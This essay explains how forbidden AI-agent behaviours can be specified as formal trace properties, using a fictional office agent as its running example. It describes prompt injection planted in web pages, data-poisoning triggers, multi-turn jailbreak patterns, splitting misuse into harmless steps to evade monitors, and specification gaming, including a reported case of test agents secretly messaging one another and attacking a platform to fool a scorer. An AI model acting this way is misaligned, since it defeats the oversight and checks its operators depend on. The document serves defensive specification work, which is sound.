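# Specifying unexpected and malicious behaviours of AI systems as formal properties to be excluded

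## What it means to specify a forbidden behaviour

Formal specification means stating mathematically what a system must do or must never do. It is part of formal methods, a branch of computer science that also covers designing systems to meet specifications and checking that they do. Chip designers use these techniques routinely, and programmers have used them to find bugs and security holes (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

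A forbidden behaviour is something the designer wants the system never to do, whatever input it receives from users or anyone else. To specify one is to describe it so exactly that anyone with a full record of what the system did could tell, without judgement calls, whether it happened. This is hard for a chip and harder for an AI agent, a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on keeping such agents within rules, and its first finding was that specification is the bottleneck.

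### An office agent

A fictional company has given a language model tools to read customer records, search the web, send mail and make payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents of this sort as "rapidly becoming more powerful and common", with incidents mounting. A customer writes to the company to say that a delivery charge is wrong. The company's agent opens her record, looks up the courier's tariff on the web, mails her a corrected invoice and refunds the difference.

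None of those four steps is alarming on its own, and the same would be true of many runs that end badly. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that harm in real agents rarely shows in any single tool call. A transfer is dangerous because of where the agent got the payee, and a deletion because nobody approved it. So a designer has to define forbidden behaviour in terms of whole runs.

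### Traces, properties and predicates

A trace records one run of a system as a sequence of states or actions. For a tool-using agent, Kekatos and colleagues define the trace as the user's messages, the model's messages, the tool calls and their results. The trace does not include the model's internal reasoning, so no rule about these traces can refer to it.

In formal specification, a property is the set of traces of all runs that count as acceptable. This set is usually infinite, so a formula is used to define it. The definition comes from the theory of concurrent programs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, which is its trace. If a program stops, its last state is repeated forever. A run has the property if its trace is in the set. A system has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set, so it fails if even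 one possible run is bad.

Formulas are built from predicates, which are tests that are true or false of a state, an action or an output. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) works through the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. The rule requires two predicates, one true of states in which the system reads a file and one true of states in which it writes to the network, plus the order of the two events. An operating system can evaluate both predicates easily. The office agent's designer will want a predicate like "this message contains customer data", which is harder to evaluate. For example, it is unclear whether "our client in Leeds is late again" contains customer data. A rule can be worthless if a predicate gives the wrong answer, even when the logic around it is flawless.

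The trace also has to record whatever the rule mentions. Kekatos and colleagues replayed stored agent runs through a monitor with five general rules, each requiring some earlier approval, consent or confirmation before a risky action. The stored runs came from AgentDojo, a public collection of attacks on agents, and contained no approvals. The monitor therefore flagged risky actions almost indiscriminately. On the banking tasks, it fired in 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs. The formulas were fine, but a monitor can't distinguish approved payments from unapproved ones unless the system logs approvals.

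### The verification question

A formal specification is a precise, mathematical statement of what a system should or should not do. Here it consists of one or more properties written as formulas. A designer can then ask whether a system S, running in an environment E, satisfies a formula φ. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) writes this question as S ∥ E ⊨ φ, where ∥ means "running alongside" and ⊨ means "satisfies". A verifier, the program that does the checking, returns yes or no. If the answer is no, it typically also returns an error trace, a run that violates φ, which the engineer can use to find the problem.

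For the office agent, S is the language model, its four tools, and any permissions and filters the company has placed on them. E is everything S deals with, including customers, staff, the web, the bank, and any attacker. φ might be "never pay an account that nobody in the finance department has approved".

S is deliberately this broad. Seshia and colleagues ask what a formal specification of a car's pedestrian detector would look like, and suggest that nobody may need one. One can easily write the requirement that the car keep a minimum distance from every object, without referring to any learned component. *Soteria* (2026) takes the same approach to language-model agents. It defines an agent as a model, a set of tools, the state of the outside environment and a set of specifications, which are formulas over traces. One of its examples requires the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling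 it, regardless of how the model arrived at the cancellation.

The environment model E causes more trouble. A positive result from the verifier holds only for the environment that was modelled. Engineers usually guard against omissions by letting E include some behaviours that could never occur, and this works well for device drivers. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables, and they expect an overly permissive model to produce a very large number of false alarms. The environment of an agent that reads arbitrary web pages seems more like the car's than the device driver's.

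The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, compares the three main ways to check whether any run of a system breaks φ. Proof establishes mathematically that no run does, but it scales badly and often cannot handle conditions that depend on meaning. Testing looks for violations in a sample of runs, so it guarantees nothing about the rest. Monitoring tracks a live run and intervenes when the run is about to break a rule, but there is often no ground truth to check the monitor's readings against.

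### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties one might want to prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen. In his worked example, one process puts messages into a buffer while another takes them out, and the first must never add a message to a full buffer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for instance that a program given correct input eventually finishes.

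The rule about unapproved payments is a safety property, while "every customer who writes in eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property. The two differ in how a run can break them.

Suppose that at step 12 the agent pays an account nobody has approved. No later step can bring that trace back into the set of acceptable traces, since an approval at step 13 comes too late. The first twelve steps are a bad prefix, which Kupferman and Vardi (2013) define as a finite sequence that no continuation can turn into a member of the set. The first eleven steps are not a bad prefix, because the agent could still have stopped there. A property is a safety property exactly when every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider put the same condition informally, saying that the "bad thing" must be irremediable and must happen at an identifiable point.

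The rule about replies has no bad prefixes. Even if a customer has waited three weeks, the reply could still come tomorrow, so no finite part of the run can prove a violation. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property. If a reply is due within two working days, the run has violated the rule once that time passes without one, and nothing later can undo the violation. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, describes the same change for access to shared computing resources, where replacing "nobody waits forever" with "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum" produces a safety property.

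"Irremediable" here means that a violation stays in the trace even if its effects are undone. If the bank reverses an unapproved payment an hour later, the trace still contains a payment without approval. If the designer cares only about the money coming back, the rule should be "every unapproved payment is eventually reversed", which is a liveness property. Adding "within 24 hours" makes it a safety property again.

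The line matters in practice because of what a monitor can do. Schneider showed that a mechanism which only watches the steps of a run, and halts it before a violation, can enforce safety properties and nothing else. The reason is simple enough: such a mechanism has no access to the future, so it must decide on the steps so far. (The converse fails. Some safety properties have no such mechanism either.)

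Most requirements of the form "never do X" are safety properties, because X is usually an event, such as sending an email or making a payment, and the run up to and including that event is the bad prefix. But "never leave a customer without an answer" is a liveness property, although it is phrased as a prohibition. "Never let the salary file influence what outsiders see" is what Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty, because a violation shows only when one compares several runs. A requirement can also combine safety and liveness. "Pay the supplier, but only after approval" has a safety part (no payment before approval) and a liveness part (the payment does happen). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

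An agent that never calls a tool satisfies the payment rule and any other rule that only forbids tool calls, so compliance with prohibitions alone is a poor measure of a system's usefulness. Dantas and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent completes it correctly and its plan satisfies the safety property.

### The wider use of the word "safety"

Writers on AI mostly use "safety" in a broader sense. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* found no single concise definition among the workshop's participants. Their examples ranged from "a quadrotor does not hit the ceiling" to "bad things do not happen". Some tied safety to adversaries, and some to whether people can understand what the system is doing. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the term should cover any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits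 the term to unintended harm, but notes that influential reports use it for the full range of risks from advanced AI.

Neither the strict nor the broad sense of "safety" contains the other. "The agent sends no mail on Tuesdays" is a safety property in Lamport's sense, but it doesn't protect anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists effects on the labour market and on human autonomy among its risks, but it is hard to identify a single step in a run that would count as the violation. Proving that an agent has a safety property therefore establishes much less than showing that the agent is safe.

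### Unexpected and malicious behaviour

Behaviour is unexpected when nobody foresaw it, and malicious when someone or something aims to cause harm. These properties are independent, though people confuse them. A new kind of attack is both unexpected and malicious. Mail with hidden instructions for an AI reader is malicious, but any competent designer now expects it. A mail tool that quietly attaches the whole earlier conversation to every reply may surprise everyone, even though nobody intended harm.

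Unexpected and malicious behaviours cause different problems for a specification. When a behaviour is unexpected, the specification may have no rule against it. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe systems that operate in an "open context", an environment nobody can describe fully enough to say what the system should do in every condition. Some of the conditions are unknown before they occur and perhaps unknowable. This leaves a gap between the function the designers intended and the one they specified.

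With malicious behaviour, a rule forbidding it may well exist, but somebody is looking for a way around it. A rule that fails in one run out of a million may be tolerable when runs arise by chance, but it is close to useless when an attacker can choose the run.

### Four sources, one outcome

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks by who the adversary is. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system itself in misalignment, where the system takes actions it knows its developer did not intend. Mistakes have no adversary and happen because the world is complicated. A further group, structural risks, arises among many agents with no single one at fault, so it can be set aside for a lone office agent. For writing rules, it helps to add the outsider who never speaks to the agent directly but controls something it reads. This gives four sources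 of bad behaviour: a design mistake, a misusing user, an attacker's input, and a harmful tendency in the model.

Take one outcome the company wants to forbid: the agent mails a customer's record to someone who is neither that customer nor an employee.

Ms Berg's record can go to the wrong customer by mistake because the mail tool completes addresses from the first few letters and another customer shares her surname.

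A user can cause the forbidden behaviour. For example, a clerk who is leaving for a competitor might ask the agent to summarise each large account, then to send "my notes" to a private address. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that misuse is almost by definition designed to avoid detection, and that people can carry it out through a series of tasks that each look benign.

An outside attacker can steer an agent into a harmful sequence of ordinary calls by planting an instruction in an email or web page, as Kekatos and colleagues describe. For example, a courier's tariff page might contain text, invisible to human readers, that tells any AI agent to email the record it has open to a certain address.

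The cause may also be in the model. Someone may have secretly added examples to its training data so that a particular phrase triggers the forwarding, which is a form of data poisoning attack. Alternatively, the tendency may have developed during training without anyone intending it.

All four traces contain the same two events: a record is opened, and a mail containing that record is sent to the wrong person. One rule therefore rejects them all, and the designer can write it without determining anyone's motives. The source of the behaviour still matters for checking the rule, because a week of tests with friendly mail has a fair chance of turning up the case of the two Bergs but almost no chance of turning up the one with the planted phrase.

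However, some malicious behaviour leaves no such mark. Suppose the clerk sets up a sham supplier, gets it approved through the usual channels and tells the agent to pay its invoice. The trace can match that of an honest payment, so no predicate on the trace can distinguish them. The company can record more in the trace, such as who owns each account, or it can accept that φ does not cover this fraud and leave it to the auditors.

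## Finding the behaviours to forbid and estimating how many were missed

Engineers have to think of a behaviour before they can write a rule against it. They have several procedures for finding such behaviours, which differ mainly in where they start. Some start with what people stand to lose or what an attacker wants, others with past incidents, existing prohibitions or recordings of malicious programs. Each procedure tends to miss whatever its starting point leaves out, so it is better to use several and compare the lists.

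### Working back from losses

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. It treats an accident as a failure to control the whole system, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the procedure.

The analyst first lists losses that some stakeholder would find unacceptable, such as the loss of a life, an aircraft or sensitive information. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are system states that the designer has some control over and that lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a town is not, because engineers can't control the wind. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes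 "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what and checks whether giving each command, withholding it, giving it at the wrong moment or keeping it up for the wrong length of time could cause a hazard. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these unsafe cases might come about.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to agents. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and emails the people affected. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to the colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works.

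To catch such a case in advance, the analyst lists the stakeholders and what each of them values, then identifies a loss that would violate each value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause these losses, decides which losses are worth addressing, and writes requirements for those.

### The office agent, from loss to requirement

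The office agent's direct stakeholders are the clerks who use it and the customers who write in. Suppliers have a stake too, and so does anyone whose name happens to appear in a customer's record. Customers value their privacy and the company values its money, which gives two losses:

- L1: a customer's data reaches someone with no right to it.
- L2: the company's money goes to someone it does not owe.

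A first attempt at a hazard for L1 might be "the agent has a customer's record open while it reads a web page". In a worst-case environment this does lead to the loss, since the page may contain a planted instruction. But the agent needed both the record and the courier's tariff to correct the delivery charge, and the *STPA Handbook* excludes states that a system must normally be in to do its job. ("Aircraft in flight" fails for the same reason.) The hazards have to be narrower:

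- H1: an outgoing message contains a customer's data, and the address belongs neither to that customer nor to the company. (Leads to L1.)
- H2: a payment order names an account that the finance department has not approved. (Leads to L2.)

The control structure is short. Clerks instruct the agent, the agent commands its four tools, and the finance department approves accounts. For two of the commands, the four ways of being unsafe look like this:

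| | Send mail | Make payment |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent corrects an invoice and never tells the customer | The agent does not pay a refund that the company owes |
| Given | The agent mails Ms Berg's record to the other Berg | The agent pays an account that nobody has approved |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent mails a new invoice before checking the tariff | The agent pays first and asks for approval afterwards |
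| Too long or too short | A forwarding rule for one clerk's holiday stays on for months | A monthly payment continues after the contract has ended |

Every entry has to name a circumstance, because engineers would not build in a command that was unsafe in all circumstances. This makes the table easy to translate into properties of traces. In the second row, for instance, the command is the last step of a bad prefix, and the circumstance is a condition on the run's state at that step. Entries in the top row have no such last step, so they are liveness properties until someone adds a deadline. A designer listing forbidden actions would probably have left them out.

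Inverting H1 gives the requirement that mail with a customer's data may go only to that customer or to a company address. Doshi and colleagues would turn this sentence into a formal specification, since a model may interpret it loosely and nobody can verify that the model complies. Modelled on their calendar rules, the specification would have three clauses. Every field of a record is private to the customer and the company. Anything the agent derives from a private field is at least as private. No call to the mail tool may include data that the recipient is not allowed to see. The second clause covers the summaries that the departing clerk wants to send out as "my notes". Because the test checks addresses, the clerk's private mailbox counts as outside the company, even though the clerk is still an employee.

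Constraints can also specify what must happen after a hazard occurs. The *STPA Handbook* gives examples of the form "if the hazard occurs, then ...", and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses the same form for frontier AI systems. For H2, such a constraint could require the agent to stop all payments and alert the finance department as soon as it detects an unapproved payment.

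Doshi and colleagues checked their calendar rules on a formal model of the agent. Without the rules, the checker quickly found runs in which private data was sent out by email. With the rules, it checked all runs up to a set length and found no such leaks, and harmless rescheduling was still possible. The rules therefore exclude the hazards that the analysts listed, at least in the model, but the check provides no evidence about hazards they did not list.

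STPA misses losses that no stakeholder mentions. This is a serious problem for agents with a wide remit. Doshi and colleagues consider only agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for broader agents. STPA's later steps also assume that people engineered the system's components, and *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts must reinterpret those steps for behaviour that a neural network has learned. For the office agent, an analyst can say which emails would be unsafe, but has no design document that explains why the model might send one.

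Analysts may also use a language model to do the STPA, but this tool can itself go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such tools and found hazards that an ordinary analysis misses because it covers only the target system. One was a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and another was a report mailed out with unresolved validation errors.

### Misuse cases and attack trees

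In STPA, the phrase "worst-case environment" can cover attackers but gives little idea of what they would try. Security engineers have two techniques that start with the attacker.

A use case describes, step by step, something a user wants to do with a system. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl define a misuse case as a completed sequence of actions that results in loss for the organisation or for some stakeholder. They advise writing the ordinary use cases first, because "If there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse". The analyst then adds the likely misusers, as specifically as possible ("a competitor" is better than "an attacker"), and checks which ordinary functions each misuse relies on. This check matters because many threats rely almost entirely on ordinary functions. The departing clerk, for example, only asks the agent for summaries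 and outgoing mail, which the company bought it to provide.

Sindre and Opdahl also treat what the company wants to prevent as a requirement and how to prevent it as a design decision. A designer who starts by writing "block attachments over 10 MB" has specified one possible remedy without stating the forbidden behaviour.

Attack trees break a single goal into the ways of reaching it. In the scheme of Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, the goal is the root, and each node below is either an OR node, where any one child is enough, or an AND node, where the attacker needs all of them. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child and an AND node as much as its children together. With invented prices, a tree for the office agent might begin:

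- Goal: obtain a customer's record (OR)
  - Bribe a clerk: €5,000
  - Make the agent mail it (AND)
    - Plant text on a page that the agent will read: €300
    - Find a wording that the model obeys: €200
    - Open a mailbox: free

The cheapest attack costs €500. If the company limits the mail tool to addresses already on file, and getting an address onto the file costs €10,000, the cost of the second branch rises to €10,500 and the clerk becomes the cheapest route. The root of the tree is the behaviour to forbid, and the branches show what a rule has to withstand. Blocking one child of an AND node is enough to block that node.

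*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* reports an experiment in which industrial practitioners tried both techniques at their workplaces. Attack trees tended to help them identify more threats, as in two earlier experiments with students. Misuse cases tended to help them identify threats from earlier stages of development, so there is some reason to use both.

An attack tree leaves out the mix-up between the two Bergs because it was nobody's goal. Misuse cases can include accidents, but an analyst focused on malicious actors may overlook them. Neither technique provides a way to tell when the analysis is complete. Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to extend, over several months if necessary, and admits that an attack may always have been forgotten.

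### Red-teaming and incident records

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find unwanted behaviours. For language models, this is hard to replace with analysis on paper, because nobody can predict from a model's design how it will respond to a particular wording. Incident records also reveal unwanted behaviours, from real attacks and accidents.

Each incident yields one bad trace, and the analyst has to decide how far to generalise from it. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-sharing platform GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read files in a private repository and publish their contents in a public one. The rule "Never copy files from a private repository to a public one" would have excluded that incident, but it doesn't cover the office agent. "Never send anything derived from a private source to a public destination" covers both agents, but it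 would also stop the company from publishing its own price list if the draft was in a private folder. One way to choose is to check each candidate rule against stored harmless runs and count how many it would have stopped.

Incident records contain only what somebody noticed and reported. If someone receives a misdirected record and deletes it without telling anyone, no incident is recorded. A red team's findings depend on its skills and the time it had. Rules derived from past problems also tend to be narrow, and Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, warn that new problems may fall outside all of them.

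### Prohibitions that already exist

The analyst collects candidate behaviours from law, company policy and the rules that developers publish for their models, keeping every sentence that forbids something the agent's tools could do. Some of these sentences are almost formal already. For example, formalising "No payment above €5,000 without two signatures" requires only an amount and a count of signatures. Others, such as "Treat customer information with appropriate care", contain no usable predicate.

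The main gap is that most of these texts were written for people. For example, staff handbooks don't forbid clerks from following instructions in white text on a white web page, because clerks wouldn't see them.

Bajgar and Horenovsky propose negative human rights as prohibitions general enough to cover situations that nobody has foreseen. A negative right, such as the right to life or property, protects its holder from interference, whereas a positive right entitles the holder to something, such as education. They argue that negative rights are already widely accepted, while people disagree about "human values". They cite a review of 84 published lists of AI principles, of which 60 included avoiding harm and 47 included privacy. They find that almost all such lists lack detail on what the terms mean.

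The proposal borrows from law to give the rights a definite meaning. A behaviour complies if and only if a designated system of adjudication would judge that it does. The adjudicators would hear only a small minority of cases, and AI systems would learn to predict the verdicts and discard any plan likely to violate a right.

This widens the coverage but makes the formal specification harder to check, because the predicate becomes "the adjudicators would find a violation" and a monitor can only estimate its value. Bajgar and Horenovsky present the proposal as a framing for future technical work, and parts of it assume systems that are very good at predicting the effects of their actions. For the office agent, the rights are more useful as a checklist. Going through them might prompt a designer to ask whether the agent could ever accuse a customer of fraud in an email to a third party.

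### Mining rules from malicious and harmless programs

In all these procedures, people say which behaviours are bad. *Mining Specifications of Malicious Behavior* (Christodorescu, Jha and Kruegel, 2007) instead presents an algorithm that infers the bad behaviours by comparing malicious programs with harmless ones.

The algorithm runs a piece of malware in a sealed environment and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or send data. It then builds a graph whose nodes are the calls and whose edges link calls that depend on one another, such as a call that opens a file and a later call that writes to it. It builds the same kind of graph for several harmless programs. For each harmless graph, the algorithm finds the smallest connected pieces of the malware's graph that the harmless graph lacks, then pools these pieces as candidate rules.

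System calls are a good level for such rules because a malware author can rewrite the code without changing what it does to the machine. Fredrikson, Jha and colleagues point out in *Synthesizing Near-Optimal Malware Specifications from Suspicious Behaviors* that variants are a problem because much malware is open source. In the 2007 experiments, four later variants of the email worm Netsky matched a rule that the algorithm had mined from the first variant, although the researchers could not test every variant because of limitations in the detector.

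The main test used 16 worms and six harmless programs, including a web browser and two mail programs. Human analysts had described 128 behaviours across the 16 worms, and the mined rules matched 97 of them, or about three quarters. They matched the whole list for only one worm. The algorithm produced some 1,300 further rules, which Christodorescu and colleagues judged to be of no security interest. Many only described reading system settings that no harmless program in the sample happened to read. So mining reduced the experts' work without replacing it, because somebody still had to pick out fewer than a hundred useful rules from about 1,400.

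The algorithm missed that the first Netsky worm saved a compressed copy of itself in a system folder. Compression had changed the data, so the algorithm found no link between reading the original and writing the copy. It also missed the worm's ability to spread through network drives, because the worm didn't do so during the recorded run.

Both problems would recur if the company mined its agent's tool calls. The 2007 algorithm traced text from one call to another by looking for shared strings longer than 12 characters, but a language model that has read a customer's record can write "our client in Leeds is late again" without copying any such string. If none of the harmless runs contains an email to the company's outside auditor, mining may well produce a rule against writing to the auditor.

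Another limit is that the mined rules can express only safety properties, as Christodorescu and colleagues note. The rules cannot capture an attack that makes a service stop responding, which violates a liveness property, or a leak that can be detected only by comparing several runs.

Mining can also describe permitted behaviours rather than forbidden ones. *Specification Mining* infers rules of correct use from working programs, on the maxim that "Common behavior is correct behavior", and has an expert examine and refine the results.

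### Building a rule set from nothing: SpecGuard

The most detailed recent account of the whole process concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to give help it should refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads the request over several messages that each look innocent. According to *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), nobody had previously written formal rules defining which conversations count as multi-turn jailbreaks. Designers of self-driving cars can formalise traffic law, but multi-turn jailbreaks had no equivalent text.

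Li and colleagues drew requirements from safety policies and lists of content risks, for example that a model must not provide actionable methods for a harmful aim. From published studies of jailbreaks, they took patterns that develop over time, such as a user stating an aim in one message and writing "continue" in the next. They used three public collections of conversations, which included attacks, refusals and harmless chats, to test whether a program could detect the relevant facts in real text. They did not derive the facts from the labels in those collections, because the rules might then have only repeated the labellers' verdicts.

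They broke each requirement down into facts and admitted a fact as a predicate only if it passed four tests:

1. A program can establish it from the conversation so far, without looking ahead.
2. It records an observation and not a verdict.
3. It separates at least one pair of similar conversations that differ in safety.
4. Several rules can reuse it, and the text that supports it stays attached.

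"The model delivered harmful help" fails the second test. SpecGuard instead has separate predicates for a harmful objective, a request for execution, substantive content, procedural detail and an effective refusal. One rule forbids any round of conversation in which the first four hold and the fifth does not. The final set has 15 predicates and ten rules, four about a single round and six about two consecutive rounds. Breaking any rule depends on something in the model's reply, so a user can't trigger a violation merely by asking.

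Li and colleagues froze the predicates and rules before the evaluation, which prevented them from adjusting the rules to fit the test. The rules caught over 90% of the positive cases on each of three benchmarks. Freezing does not help with jailbreaks unlike any in the literature, because the patterns came from there.

The four tests also apply to the office agent. "The agent leaked data" is a verdict, so it can't be used. "The mail contains text derived from record R" and "the address belongs to the customer in record R" are observations. The second distinguishes a mail to Ms Berg from a mail to the other Berg.

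### Estimating what is missing

If two teams list behaviours independently, the overlap between their lists allows a first guess at how many both missed. Say the STPA team lists 30 behaviours and the red team 24, with 18 on both lists. The red team found 18 of the STPA team's 30, or 60%. If its 24 are also 60% of all behaviours, there are 40 in total. The two lists together contain 36, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. For forbidden behaviours the estimate is probably too low, because both teams will think of the obvious ones and overlook the same obscure ones.

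Once violations have accumulated, the Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next one will be of a new type. It is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of violations. If the company has sorted 300 recorded violations into 40 types, and 12 of those types occur exactly once, the estimate is 12/300, or 4%.

If we set aside one of the 300 violations and treat it as the next to arrive, its type is new only if none of the other 299 shares it. Doing this with each violation in turn gives 12 that are new, hence the estimate of 12/300, or 4%. On average this estimate is slightly too high, by at most 1/300. Chance can cause a larger error, because another 300 violations might easily have produced 7 or 17 types seen once, so the true figure could well be 2% or 6%.

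The 4% is a probability and not a count. It could come from one missing type or from a hundred very rare ones, and it says nothing about how bad they are. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The violations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the next violation will come from the same distribution. A faulty mail template that causes 50 identical violations breaks the first part, and a new version of the model breaks the second.
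- Whoever keeps the record can recognise a violation for which no rule exists yet. Types that nobody recognises never enter the count.
- The company settled how to sort violations into types before it counted. Broad enough types bring the estimate down to zero, and if every violation is its own type, it rises to 100%.

When testing has produced no violations to sort, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the violation rate. If each run violates a rule with probability p, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 runs would show at least one violation more than 95% of the time.

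With a bound of 0.1%, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a week could still commit ten violations a week. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean runs.

The rule of three assumes independent runs that resemble real use, and a checker that detects every violation. If the testers made their 3,000 runs by varying 30 templates, they may have closer to 30 independent trials, for which the bound is about 10%. If the runs are independent but the checker detects only half of all violations, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The checker also detects only behaviours already listed, so a clean result does not bound the rate of unlisted ones. Both estimates treat runs as random draws, so neither holds when an attacker chooses the input.

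## Choosing between a list of what is forbidden and a list of what is permitted

The two teams' combined lists contain 36 behaviours to forbid, and the company has probably missed at least four others. A negative specification states what a system must never do, so the agent could still do the missing four. A positive specification states what the system may or must do and excludes everything else, including the missing four unless somebody had permitted them by mistake.

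A list of forbidden behaviours and a list of permitted ones can define the same set of traces, since a set can be defined by describing either its members or everything outside it. For example, "never mail an address that is not on file" and "mail only addresses that are on file" define the same set. The choice matters because the people who write the list will not think of most of the traces an agent could produce. A list of forbidden behaviours accepts those traces by default, while a list of permitted behaviours rejects them.

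We have several reasons to expect bad runs to collect in the gaps in a list. If they were spread evenly instead, a list that covered 90% of them might be good enough.

### Harmful tasks made of harmless steps

A monitor that checks each action separately against a list of forbidden actions cannot stop the departing clerk's theft without also stopping some honest runs. The theft consists of opening a record, summarising it and mailing the summary to an outside address. Each of these actions also occurs in honest runs, since the company sometimes mails summaries to its auditor. The same limit applies to any harmful run whose every step also occurs in a harmless one.

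A designer can get round this by writing rules about whole traces, but a trace has to end somewhere, and the clerk can work outside it. The clerk can ask for one account a day over a month, in separate sessions, or can photograph the screen after the agent writes the summary. Joining all of a clerk's sessions into one long trace catches the daily requests, but nothing the company logs will reveal the photograph.

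Limiting a total can also help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that formally verified network infrastructure could help guarantee that an agent cannot upload more than a set amount of data to external networks. A thief can't evade this cap by splitting the upload into innocent-looking parts, because the parts add up to the same total. The cap protects large files better than small ones. The weights of a large AI model, the numbers it learned in training, might fill a terabyte, which would take a thousand days to steal at one gigabyte a day. A customer's record might fill only two kilobytes, so the same cap would let half a million of them out every day.

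The splitting argument is decisive against lists of single actions. It is weaker against rules over long traces, where it mostly shows that somebody has to decide how long a trace should be.

### Unlisted routes to the same end

Some systems find the gaps without any attacker. In specification gaming, a system achieves its literal objective but not the result its designers wanted. For example, in 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

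If a designer forbids the plan that such a system ranks highest, the system moves to the best plan the rule doesn't cover, which is often similar to the forbidden one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose the company rewards its agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to refund everyone. The company forbids refunds above €50 without approval, so the agent issues two refunds of €49. The company then allows only one refund per complaint, so the agent opens a second complaint on the customer's behalf and issues the second refund without breaking either rule.

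According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI was running agents in July 2026 on a cybersecurity test that was supposed to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through the shared store from which they installed software. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

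Goodhart's law describes the same effect. In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Many predicates on a forbidden list are such regularities. For example, "the mail has a large attachment" may identify leaks quite well in last year's mail, when nobody was choosing attachments to get past a filter.

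Selecting from many plans can quickly defeat a good filter. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter recognises 99% of harmful plans. If an agent considers a single harmful plan, the filter misses it 1% of the time. Now suppose the agent searches through many plans and takes the highest-scoring one that passes, and that 100 harmful plans score above every harmless one. If the filter's misses are independent, it catches all 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the agent ends up with a harmful plan about 63% of the time. With 1,000 such plans, that figure rises above 99.99%.

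This calculation assumes that the objective favours the harmful plans. An agent with no reason to hand out refunds would not search for loopholes in the refund rule, and rewarding it for complaints that customers agree are settled might do more good than ten further prohibitions. The calculation also applies to permitted lists. If one entry is too loose, a hard enough search will find the worst thing it allows. But a permitted list leaves a much smaller space to search, which a designer has a better chance of checking.

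### What the undecidability theorems rule out

No program can correctly decide whether any given piece of software is harmful, so a designer cannot use one in place of a list. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Fred Cohen proved the corresponding result for computer viruses in the 1980s.

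Cohen's proof starts by assuming that there is a detector D that correctly decides whether any given program is a virus. We can then construct a program P that contains D, runs D on P itself, and does the opposite of what the result implies. If D classifies P as a virus, P does nothing. If D classifies P as not a virus, P infects other files. D is wrong in both cases, so no such detector can exist. The proof also works if "infects other files" is replaced with "pays an unapproved account".

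The conclusion holds only if D always answers, is always right and handles every program, and designers can give up any of these requirements. Most designers are willing to reject some good programs. Adam Chlipala points out in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that a compiler enforcing an undecidable condition would block some programs that satisfy it. Type checkers already refuse some programs that would have run correctly, and programmers rewrite them.

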